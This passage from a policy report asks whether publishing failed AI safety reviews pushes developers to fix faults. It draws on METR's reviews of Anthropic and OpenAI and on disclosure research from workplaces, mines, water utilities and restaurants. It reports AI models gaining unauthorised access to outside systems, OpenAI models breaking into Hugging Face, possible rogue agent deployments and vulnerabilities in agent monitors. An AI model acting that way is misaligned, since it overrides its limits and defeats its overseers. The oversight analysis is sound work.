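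METR's review led Anthropic to prepare changes to its report, which METR assessed in a second document. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report still did not adequately support its conclusion. METR left both verdicts public.

It is harder to tell whether the criticism changed how Anthropic works. METR had recommended a larger survey with better questions, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. By August, Anthropic's private risk report contained evidence of this kind, a leading indicator of how much AI was speeding up its research. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists, as a limitation of its misalignment argument, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, a concern METR had raised in October 2025 and again in March. These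 changes fit METR's advice, but Anthropic had its own reasons to make them. Its models were improving quickly, and an internal team had reviewed the first sabotage report in parallel with METR.

### From a publication veto to redactions

METR's terms for publishing changed during this series. In October 2025, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before release. METR described an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the review for confidential information but would not approve or reject its conclusions about safety. Anthropic made no changes to the review.

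METR had more freedom when it assessed four companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made one highly robust against attempts to stop it. None of the companies had the right to approve the report, and each received a draft a week before publication only as notice.

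The companies had other ways to limit what the public learned. Any of them could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also wrote that it had sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with companies had affected some of its decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so readers could learn that the industry had a problem but not which company had it worst. This removes most of the pressure that *Gender Shades* put on IBM and Microsoft.

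On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR employee-like access and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

A review under the old terms appeared five days later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that nobody gave them. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped it altogether, but did neither. METR made small changes after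 Anthropic commented, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that their conclusions did not change.

Anthropic's restraint is weaker evidence about how it would treat a really damaging review, since outsiders would never see one that it had vetoed.

By November, Anthropic's rights had narrowed. It could still redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's own approach to transparency includes such disclosures.

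### The November 2026 assessment

METR used these terms for two documents published on 5 November 2026, both about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to find and fix faults in each one.

METR had much deeper access to internal data than in its earlier reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

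The first document dealt with what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold, which the company reaches if AI makes its progress about twice as fast. In its public risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

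METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review showed that Anthropic had expressed more confidence in public than in private, though not that its public claim was false. Nobody could have discovered this difference in confidence from the public report alone.

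The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave METR's own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that different methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

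Readers could check only part of this. METR wrote that it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors progress faster. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, explains the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI and not from extra computing power or other inputs. The public evidence on test scores bears on the first condition, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons on the second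 were redacted. She still concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

It is doubtful that METR's publication prompted the admission, despite the timing. As Cotra points out, the first version of Anthropic's filing had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and investors could read that before METR published anything. METR had also been working inside the company for eleven weeks, so Anthropic may well have known its conclusions before they were published. Securities law also gives a company selling shares a strong reason to be frank about such things.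 Publication may have made the admission earlier or plainer, but the sequence of events can't establish either. The admission was also a change in what Anthropic said about its progress, not in its safeguards.

The assessment did attract attention from people who could apply pressure later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all. But he also urged Congress to obtain the full version and endorsed a journalist's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. When a report openly states that evidence is missing, legislators know where to look for it, though ordinary readers still cannot check the conclusion.

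### Faults that came to light before publication

Some of the most concrete improvements at Anthropic came from contact with reviewers before those reviewers published anything. One example is the 2025 correction about training pressure, and a more serious one followed in August 2026.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems on three occasions during cybersecurity tests. It had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found among them a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early Claude Opus 4.6.

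In all four cases, a company that built tests for Anthropic had misconfigured them, so models that had been told they were in a simulation were actually connected to the internet. After the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Anthropic notified everyone affected. Preparing for METR's review had exposed the gap, so Anthropic acted without a critical report or a question from METR.

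The fourth incident also shows a limit of published advice. In its October 2025 review, METR publicly recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers, so that the company's statements that it had found nothing concerning would be more convincing. The fourth incident occurred three months later, in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it for another seven months. In March 2026, METR took some reassurance from the weeks Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident. That statement was not wrong, because the January break-in happened in testing, but neither METR nor its readers knew about an event that might have changed their view of the model.

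Private contact also gave Anthropic early notice of weaknesses in its monitoring. An Anthropic employee started a collaboration in which one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR reports that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic knew about some of the findings before METR first discussed them publicly in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

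These cases are good evidence that publication is not always necessary for a fix, but poor evidence that private notice usually works. Outsiders know about them only because Anthropic or METR chose to describe them, and a company that ignored a private warning would be unlikely to announce it. In most of these cases, the company also expected some account to become public eventually, much as IBM and Microsoft did after Buolamwini and Gebru wrote to them.

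### The investigation at OpenAI

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI to investigate a serious incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators spent six days on site examining how the agents had behaved. They had so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their report is not strictly a failed review, because they were investigating an event rather than testing a particular safety claim, but it is a public account of a developer's failure written by outsiders.

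Readers of that report could see far more of the evidence than readers of the November assessment of Anthropic. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the investigators published an account of their methods, though not their prompts or code. In Cotra's view, a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as the investigators could. The difference between the two reports is partly because an account of what some agents did during a break-in probably helps competitors less than figures on how a company trains its models.

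OpenAI tightened several practices afterwards, including raising the alignment standards that GPT-6.1 Astra later failed to meet. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the recent run of incidents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was therefore still giving its reviewers access after an unflattering public report.

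None of this can be credited to the report alone. The break-in had embarrassed OpenAI and harmed another company, and it would have created pressure for change even without an outside investigation. METR's president also gave written testimony to the US Senate on the incident in September. Competition may also have mattered. Charnock and colleagues record that Dario Amodei of Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators before Sam Altman of OpenAI did, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft then expressed general support for the idea.

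Of all the evidence in the frontier cases, those statements come closest to showing an effect on the wider industry. They came after incidents and reviews at other companies, and they concern a practice that hardly existed before 2026. But a chief executive's general support commits the company to little, and a reviewer working inside xAI or Microsoft would be much better evidence.

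## Whether publicity makes organisations fix faults: evidence from mandatory disclosure

The cases at Anthropic and OpenAI leave it unclear how much publicity contributed to the repairs. Better evidence comes from mandatory disclosure laws, which require organisations to publish information about their performance, including bad results. These laws have covered thousands of water utilities, mines and restaurants, and economists have often compared organisations that had to disclose with similar ones that did not.

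### The choice after a failed review

Suppose a reviewer finds a gap in a developer's safeguards. Closing it would cost the developer $20 million in engineers' time and delayed sales. If the gap stays open, the developer expects to lose $8 million on average from incidents and complaints. Other people's losses might be far larger, but the developer doesn't pay for them. If the report stays private and the developer considers only its own costs, it leaves the gap open.

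Now add $30 million of damage from bad publicity. What the developer does next depends on whether closing the gap would avoid that damage.

| What happens to the result | Cost of fixing | Cost of leaving | Cheaper choice | Most it would have paid to prevent the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays private | $20m | $8m | Leave | $8m |
| Publicity hurts only if the fault remains | $20m | $38m | Fix | $20m |
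| Publicity hurts equally either way | $50m | $38m | Leave | $38m |

The last column assumes that the developer knew in advance that a review would find the fault. If publicity costs $30 million whether or not the developer fixes the gap, the developer still leaves it open. Such publicity works only before the review, but it is then the strongest incentive in the table, because the developer can avoid the cost only by preventing the fault.

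Most real publicity would fall between the last two rows, since only some customers come back after a repair. Fixing the gap costs $12 million more than leaving it, so a repair pays once it saves the developer more than $12 million of the $30 million. That requires customers and investors to hear about the repair from someone they trust, and the developer's own announcement may not be enough.

The same numbers illustrate how deterrence spillover could work on a rival with the same gap. The rival expects to lose $8 million if it leaves the gap, plus another $30 million if a reviewer exposes it. The repair costs $20 million, so it saves money only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. If the rival puts that chance at 10%, leaving the gap costs $11 million on average and it does nothing. If another company's published failure raises its estimate to 50%, leaving the gap costs $23 million on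 average and the repair becomes cheaper.

A developer may also have the cheaper option of hiding the gap from the next reviewer. If that costs $5 million, the developer pays $13 million in total and the gap stays open.

The $30 million is an invented figure, and the real figure would depend on who reacts, most obviously customers. A bank that uses a developer's coding agents might switch to a rival if it learned that the developer's monitor skips an hour of the agents' actions every night, because those actions could damage the bank's files. It would have much less reason to leave over a weak filter on questions about nerve agents, because an attack would probably hurt the bank no more than anyone else, and changing supplier wouldn't prevent one. Customers will therefore tend to punish faults that endanger them, which are often not the faults that worry policymakers most.

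Investors might care about the weak filter if they expected it to lead to lawsuits, new regulation or a delayed release. An insurer could raise the developer's premium, or refuse to cover the fault until a reviewer confirms the repair. In court, a published report could show that the developer knew about the gap, which would look much worse if it had then done nothing. Insurers and courts would therefore give the developer a reason to repair the fault after the report appears, as well as to prevent it.

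Regulators could impose fines, but the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation wouldn't cover the $12 million difference in the example. Staff may have more influence than any fine, because experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and rivals are eager to hire them.

### Workplaces that feared being next

The strongest evidence that publicising one organisation's faults deters others comes from American workplaces. In May 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

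The cutoff created something close to an experiment. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, and OSHA had not announced the rule, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below it. In an earlier draft of the paper, Johnson (2017) looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of each penalised site. Workplaces near a site just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than those near a site just below it.

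That figure understates the effect of a press release because the regional offices followed the rule loosely. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each release, a 73% fall from the average of 2.4 near sites below the cutoff.

Several checks support the result. The effect disappeared when Johnson replaced the real cutoff with arbitrary ones. Before 2009, two regions already used the $40,000 cutoff, and neighbouring workplaces improved in those regions but not in the others. The improvement appeared within six months and lasted for the three years that Johnson followed. It extended to the most hazardous kinds of violation.

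Johnson also counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers, and found 47% fewer near sites just above the cutoff. The difference is encouraging, but its size is hard to believe, because dividing by 0.26 again would mean that each press release prevented more serious accidents than normally happened in such an area. Serious accidents are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect is probably smaller.

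Fear of exposure seems to explain more of the improvement than learning from the details of someone else's case. The kinds of violation that the press releases didn't describe fell at least as much as the kinds they did. If managers had used the releases as a checklist, they would mainly have corrected the violations described.

The effect also depended heavily on workers' power. A press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces in areas where unions were relatively strong, but Johnson found no improvement where they were weak. Employers probably feared what organised workers would do with bad publicity, and non-union employers may have feared that their own workers would unionise. In slides on the same research, Johnson (2022) also reports larger effects where local newspapers were strong. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary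 of the study, warns that the decline of unions and local news may weaken the method.

There is less evidence on the publicised workplaces themselves. They seem to have improved more than workplaces with similar penalties and no press release, but OSHA revisited so few of them that Johnson calls the result only suggestive. OSHA issued releases based on the size of the penalty, regardless of what the employer did next. Much of the damage may therefore have resembled the last row of the table. Johnson cites a similar theoretical argument that a firm which has lost its reputation has little reason to improve if it gets few chances to show that it has changed.

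The figure of 210 inspections is a poor guide to AI, because it depends on how many workplaces a press release reaches. The 2017 draft estimated the equivalent at only 40 or more. It counted about 20 inspections within 5 kilometres of each site, and estimated that a release improved compliance two to three times as much as inspecting those workplaces would have. The 2022 slides extend the radius to 50 kilometres and estimate the average improvement at 75% of what inspecting each workplace would achieve, so a release would have to reach about 280 workplaces to match 210 inspections. Frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen leading developers. If a release influenced five rivals to the same degree, it would match about 4 inspections on the 2022 estimate and 10 to 15 on the 2017 one.

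A rival's failure may also surprise AI developers less than an OSHA press release surprised workplace managers. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016, so a press release could remind a manager of a regulator that seldom visited. Frontier developers watch one another closely and already expect outside reviews, so one more published failure might not change their estimate of the risk much. Even in facial analysis, where the fault was easy to test for, Amazon and Kairos still had the fault six months after the public audit of their rivals.

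### Investors who noticed and customers who could not leave

Even before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American mine operators had to report their safety records to the mining regulator, which posted them online. The Act required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include these records in their financial reports too. They also had to file a separate notice whenever they received an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. Mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC were exempt. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the two groups to measure the effect of putting already public information in front of a new audience.

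*Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers worked, reports that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the exempt mines. Investors noticed the filings, which Christensen and colleagues describe as "effectively the billboards of the financial community". When a company reported an imminent danger order to the SEC, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. For safety citations, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative.

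For a company worth $10 billion, a further 1.4% fall would be a loss of $140 million, several times the publicity cost in the fix-or-leave example. But shareholders bear this loss directly, so it affects safety only if managers care about the share price. Investors in AI companies might also react quite differently from investors in mining.

The safety gains came with a 0.9% fall in labour productivity relative to the exempt mines, so a mine with 1,000 workers would need about nine more to produce the same amount. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, notes that the researchers left open whether the gains justified this loss. Woody also criticises the exemption for burdening some companies and leaving the miners at others without the same protection. In frontier AI, the equivalent loss might be slower releases, and a developer not covered by the law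 could use the delay to catch up.

The study suggests an inexpensive improvement to the Illinois Act, which will require developers to post audit summaries on their own websites. Investors may never look there, just as many apparently ignored the mining database. They would be much more likely to see the audit's verdict if publicly traded developers also had to include it in their financial reports.

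Violations of drinking-water standards fell after American utilities had to disclose them, even though customers had almost no power. A 1996 law made utilities tell their customers about any violations each year. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. The larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. They cut severe health violations by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project's account of the study.

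A national follow-up broadly confirms the result but casts doubt on the role of the mailing. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched similar utilities and compared them before and after the rule, using data from 1990 to 2001. The smallest utilities only had to supply a report on request, while larger ones had to publish it in a newspaper, mail it, or both mail it and put it online. Disclosure reduced health-related violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years. Having to disclose mattered more than the method of disclosure, and the extra effect of mailing was not robust.

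If public pressure had caused the improvement, mailing a report to every household should have helped more than printing it in a newspaper. Market pressure was weak in any case, because nearly all these utilities were local monopolies. Baker and colleagues estimate that bottled water would have replaced only about 3% of household water use even if every household had switched to it for drinking. Political pressure remains possible, but utilities' responses did not vary with the income, ethnic make-up or party loyalty of the people they served.

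Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that utilities learned about their weaknesses by measuring and reporting their performance, though they had no data on internal procedures to test this. If they are right, an AI developer might improve just as much after a thorough private review. But utility managers may also have studied the figures more carefully because they knew customers would receive them, and the study can't rule that out.

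### Better scores without better safety

Restaurant grades used to be the standard example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998, and restaurants began to display their hygiene inspection results. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that someone cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

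Ho and colleagues then examined whether the grades had prevented illness. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, a year after the peak of the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. The outbreak was concentrated in Southern California, including Los Angeles, so as it faded, admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen faster than in the state as a whole even without the grades.

*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) tested the original method by applying it to both Los Angeles and nearby counties that had suffered the same outbreak but had not changed their grading rules. The method showed an apparent benefit from grading of roughly 24% to 27% in Los Angeles and about 27% in the nearby counties.

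In a reply, the original researchers, Jin and Leslie (2019), stood by the decline relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading had spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho give good reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, so people eating out across county lines could hardly explain an effect across the whole region. Illness had also begun to fall in 1994, nearly four years before grading started. From the first months of 1998, the fall was as large in the neighbouring counties as in Los Angeles, even though inspectors could not yet have graded most of Los Angeles County's 20,000 or more restaurants. A single large egg ranch seems to have been the main source of the outbreak, and reforms to egg production are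 a much simpler explanation for the recovery.

The claim that grades cut illness by 20% is therefore no longer good evidence for disclosure. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the higher inspection scores or customers' response, so those findings may still hold. But a restaurant can get a higher score because its kitchen is cleaner, because it has learned what inspectors look for, or because an inspector is generous. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems with grading. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

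Disclosure can do harm. Some American states published death rates for heart surgery so that patients could choose better hospitals. Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that these report cards left society worse off. Ho and colleagues attribute this to hospitals selecting their patients. Suppose a hospital operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and 10 with a 20% risk. On average, 3.8% of its patients die. If it turns away the 10 sickest, its death rate falls to 2%, though its surgeons are no better and the people who most needed the operation may not get it.

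An AI developer could do something similar by submitting a polished commercial product for review and leaving out its experimental internal agents. The developer's published results would improve, but its riskiest systems would get less scrutiny than before.

Water utilities could choose their samples in ways that made a violation less likely to show up, and earlier research in Massachusetts had found some of them doing this. Baker and colleagues could not check for it nationally, because they would have needed paper records from more than 46,000 systems. They did test whether utilities had reduced bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can raise the level of carcinogenic by-products, and found no sign that they had.

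Even without cheating, violations can fall much more than the underlying harm. Ohio required facilities to post signs wherever they released waste water into a river or lake. According to *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?*, violations fell by about a third, but total discharges fell by only 8%. A facility that was slightly over its limit can comply by making a small cut. A developer that raises a monitor's catch rate from 84% to 85% could likewise turn a failure into a pass while barely reducing the danger.

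### How well frontier AI fits the conditions

Disclosure seems to work best when the measure means the same thing for every organisation. Federal rules set limits for contaminants in drinking water, so a customer can compare one utility with another. Frontier AI has few such measures. Outsiders could verify only about a fifth of the claims in Chaudhury's sample, and the Illinois audits will mainly assess each developer against its own framework.

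Reviewers could still agree on narrower measures. They might run every developer's monitor on the same secret set of harmful actions, or count the days each company takes to close a gap after a reviewer reports it. The facial-analysis audits used a common test of this kind.

Someone also has to be able to act on the result. Where customers have a choice, showing them the information as they choose helps. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to others. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. But customers don't always respond so strongly. Ho and colleagues cite a study of nursing-home report cards in which patients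 moved only slightly towards better homes.

AI customers could switch more easily than water customers, but they have only a few leading developers to choose from. If all of these fail the same test, a customer who needs a top model has no better option. Investors seem more likely to push developers to fix faults, particularly at publicly traded companies. Regulators matter if they impose real penalties. Johnson cites research on the Environmental Protection Agency in which inspections that ended in a fine reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect.

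Staff at AI companies are probably the closest match to the unionised workers in Johnson's study. Even without a union, AI researchers have bargaining power because they have scarce skills and can leave for a competitor. But the comparison could be weaker because factory workers who demand a guardrail are protecting themselves, while researchers who object to a weak biological safeguard are mostly protecting strangers. Researchers also often hold shares in their employer, so they may prefer that a bad result attract little attention.

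Tests of frontier AI are easy to game. A water utility can choose a convenient time or place to take its sample, but AI tests have the added problem that the model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. A developer can also train its model on tasks that resemble a published test, even without intending to cheat. Reviewers can reduce the problem by writing new tests each year, keeping them secret and choosing for themselves which systems to examine. However, new tests make it harder to compare results between years, so reviewers would need to run some old tests alongside the new ones.

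The final condition is that the organisation can repair the fault. Whether it can varies more within AI than between AI and other industries. Engineers know how to make a monitor cover the hour it skips, but nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that a capable model never deceives its users or recognises a test. For such a fault, a developer may have to withhold the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or restrict what it can do. If withholding a model costs $500 million in lost sales and releasing it with the fault costs the developer $8 million, bad publicity would have to cost more than $492 million to change the decision. Publicity of the size in the original example could get the monitor repaired, but it would hardly affect the release decision.

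## Whether reviews stay frequent and candid when results are public

Mines and water utilities had to report their bad results, but frontier developers mostly choose whether to let a reviewer in and have a large say in what the reviewer sees. The strongest objection to publishing failed reviews is that developers might use this freedom to commission fewer reviews, on narrower questions, from gentler reviewers, which would leave fewer bad reports to publish.

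### The decision to commission a review

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to have an outside reviewer test the monitor that watches its AI agents. A pass would be worth $10 million because it would win over cautious customers, and a published failure would cost $30 million. The developer puts its chance of failing at 40%. If the reviewer will publish the result either way, the review is worth an average of 0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $30 million = −$6 million, so the developer declines it. If the developer may publish a pass and keep a failure private, the review is worth an average of 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million, so the developer goes ahead with it.

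| Developer's chance of failing | Value of a review if failures become public | Value if only passes become public |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +$2m | +$8m |
| 40% | −$6m | +$6m |
| 60% | −$14m | +$4m |

With these figures, publication deters every developer whose chance of failing is above 25%, so reviewers lose access to the companies that most need review. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance of failing and another five each have a 60% chance. If they can keep failures private, all ten commission a review, and reviewers find four failures on average. If failures are made public, only the five with a 20% chance take part, and reviewers find one on average, so the number of reviews falls by half and the number of failures found falls by three-quarters.

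The calculation leaves out the value of what the developer learns from a failure. If knowing about the fault saved it more than $15 million in later incidents, the review would be worth having even if the result were published. But the developer could often learn the same thing from its own staff, or from a consultant under a confidentiality agreement. Publication might therefore lead companies to switch to private reviews more often than it leads them to stop checking their systems.

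### Reading a company's silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies can't hide bad results for long, because customers will take silence as bad news. Suppose reviewers have given ten developers scores of 10, 20, 30, up to 100. Customers know that every developer has a score, and nobody can lie about it. If all ten kept quiet, customers would assume that each had the average score of 55, so the five developers with 60 or more publish theirs. Customers then assume that a silent developer has a score of 30, the average of the remaining five, so the developers with 40 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the developer with 10 is silent, and customers can work out its score as well. If AI customers behaved like this, a law requiring publication would be unnecessary.

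Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can keep bad results private without outsiders assuming the worst, if outsiders don't know whether there is a result to hide. Suppose that 50 of 100 similar developers have had their monitors reviewed. The 30 that passed announce it, and the 20 that failed stay silent, as do the 50 that weren't reviewed. If the unreviewed developers are no better or worse than the others, 20 of them also have a monitor that would fail. So 40 of the 70 silent developers, or 57%, have a bad monitor, compared with 40% of all developers. Customers should be slightly wary of a silent developer, but one that failed still looks much better than it would if its result were public.

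Real people may be even less suspicious than this. In laboratory games, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found that players tended to withhold unfavourable information, and that other players underestimated how bad the withheld information was likely to be.

One remedy would be to announce every review when it begins, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Customers could then tell the 20 developers that failed from the 50 that had no review. However, withholding a failed result would then harm the developer almost as much as publishing it, which would bring the value of the review back towards −$6 million. An announcement rule would make results easier to interpret but could still reduce their number.

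Silence encourages reviews only if customers also penalise a developer for having had no review. That penalty would have to exceed $6 million for the developer with a 40% chance of failing, and $14 million for one with a 60% chance. A large bank, an insurer or a government department could help create the penalty by buying only from developers with a published review.

### Avoiding review

So far, bad publicity has not visibly driven the leading developers away from reviewers. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in the months after METR's unfavourable verdict of May 2026, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research test its monitoring after their public report on the Hugging Face break-in. But lawmakers were pressing both companies at the time, and each could see the other promising more openness. A smaller developer that attracts less attention might find it easier to refuse reviewers access.

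When reviews are voluntary, even a prominent developer can refuse a particular reviewer, and the system offers little recourse. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. This is not evidence that Anthropic feared publication. The refusal mainly raised concern in Britain that Washington would become the only place where governments review frontier models.

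Developers can also avoid bad results by choosing when to be reviewed. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who decide case by case may be more willing to commission a review when they expect good news. Holding reviews on regular dates would prevent this, although a developer that knows the date can tidy up its documents beforehand. Charnock and colleagues therefore also consider unannounced visits, which inspectors already make to food businesses and nuclear sites. A developer that volunteers for review may be reluctant to accept such visits, partly because visitors need security checks and supervision.

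A legal duty deals with refusal more directly, because the developer no longer decides whether a review is worth having. AVERI, a research institute led by Miles Brundage, endorsed the bill that became the Illinois audit law, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But the law has to specify clearly whom it covers. New York City's Local Law 144 left employers to judge whether they needed an audit, and few published one.

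Making audits mandatory also can't stop a developer from narrowing what the auditor checks. An Illinois audit will mainly test a company against its own framework, so publishing the result gives the company a reason to make vaguer promises when it next revises that framework.

### Choosing a lenient reviewer

A developer that can't avoid review may still be able to choose its reviewer, and publishing failures gives it a stronger reason to choose a lenient one. In the example, suppose a lenient reviewer would overlook half of the failures. The developer's chance of failing would fall from 40% to 20% with no improvement in the monitor. If failures are made public, this raises the value of the review to the developer by $8 million, from −$6 million to +$2 million. If the developer can keep failures private, the gain is only $2 million.

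The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

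Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. They picked half the plants in each region at random and changed the audit system there in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
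- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the agency also repeated readings at a random sample of these plants, but didn't use the results to reward or punish anyone. Auditors had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29% of audits at these plants. Many false readings fell just under the limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have looked suspicious.

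The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

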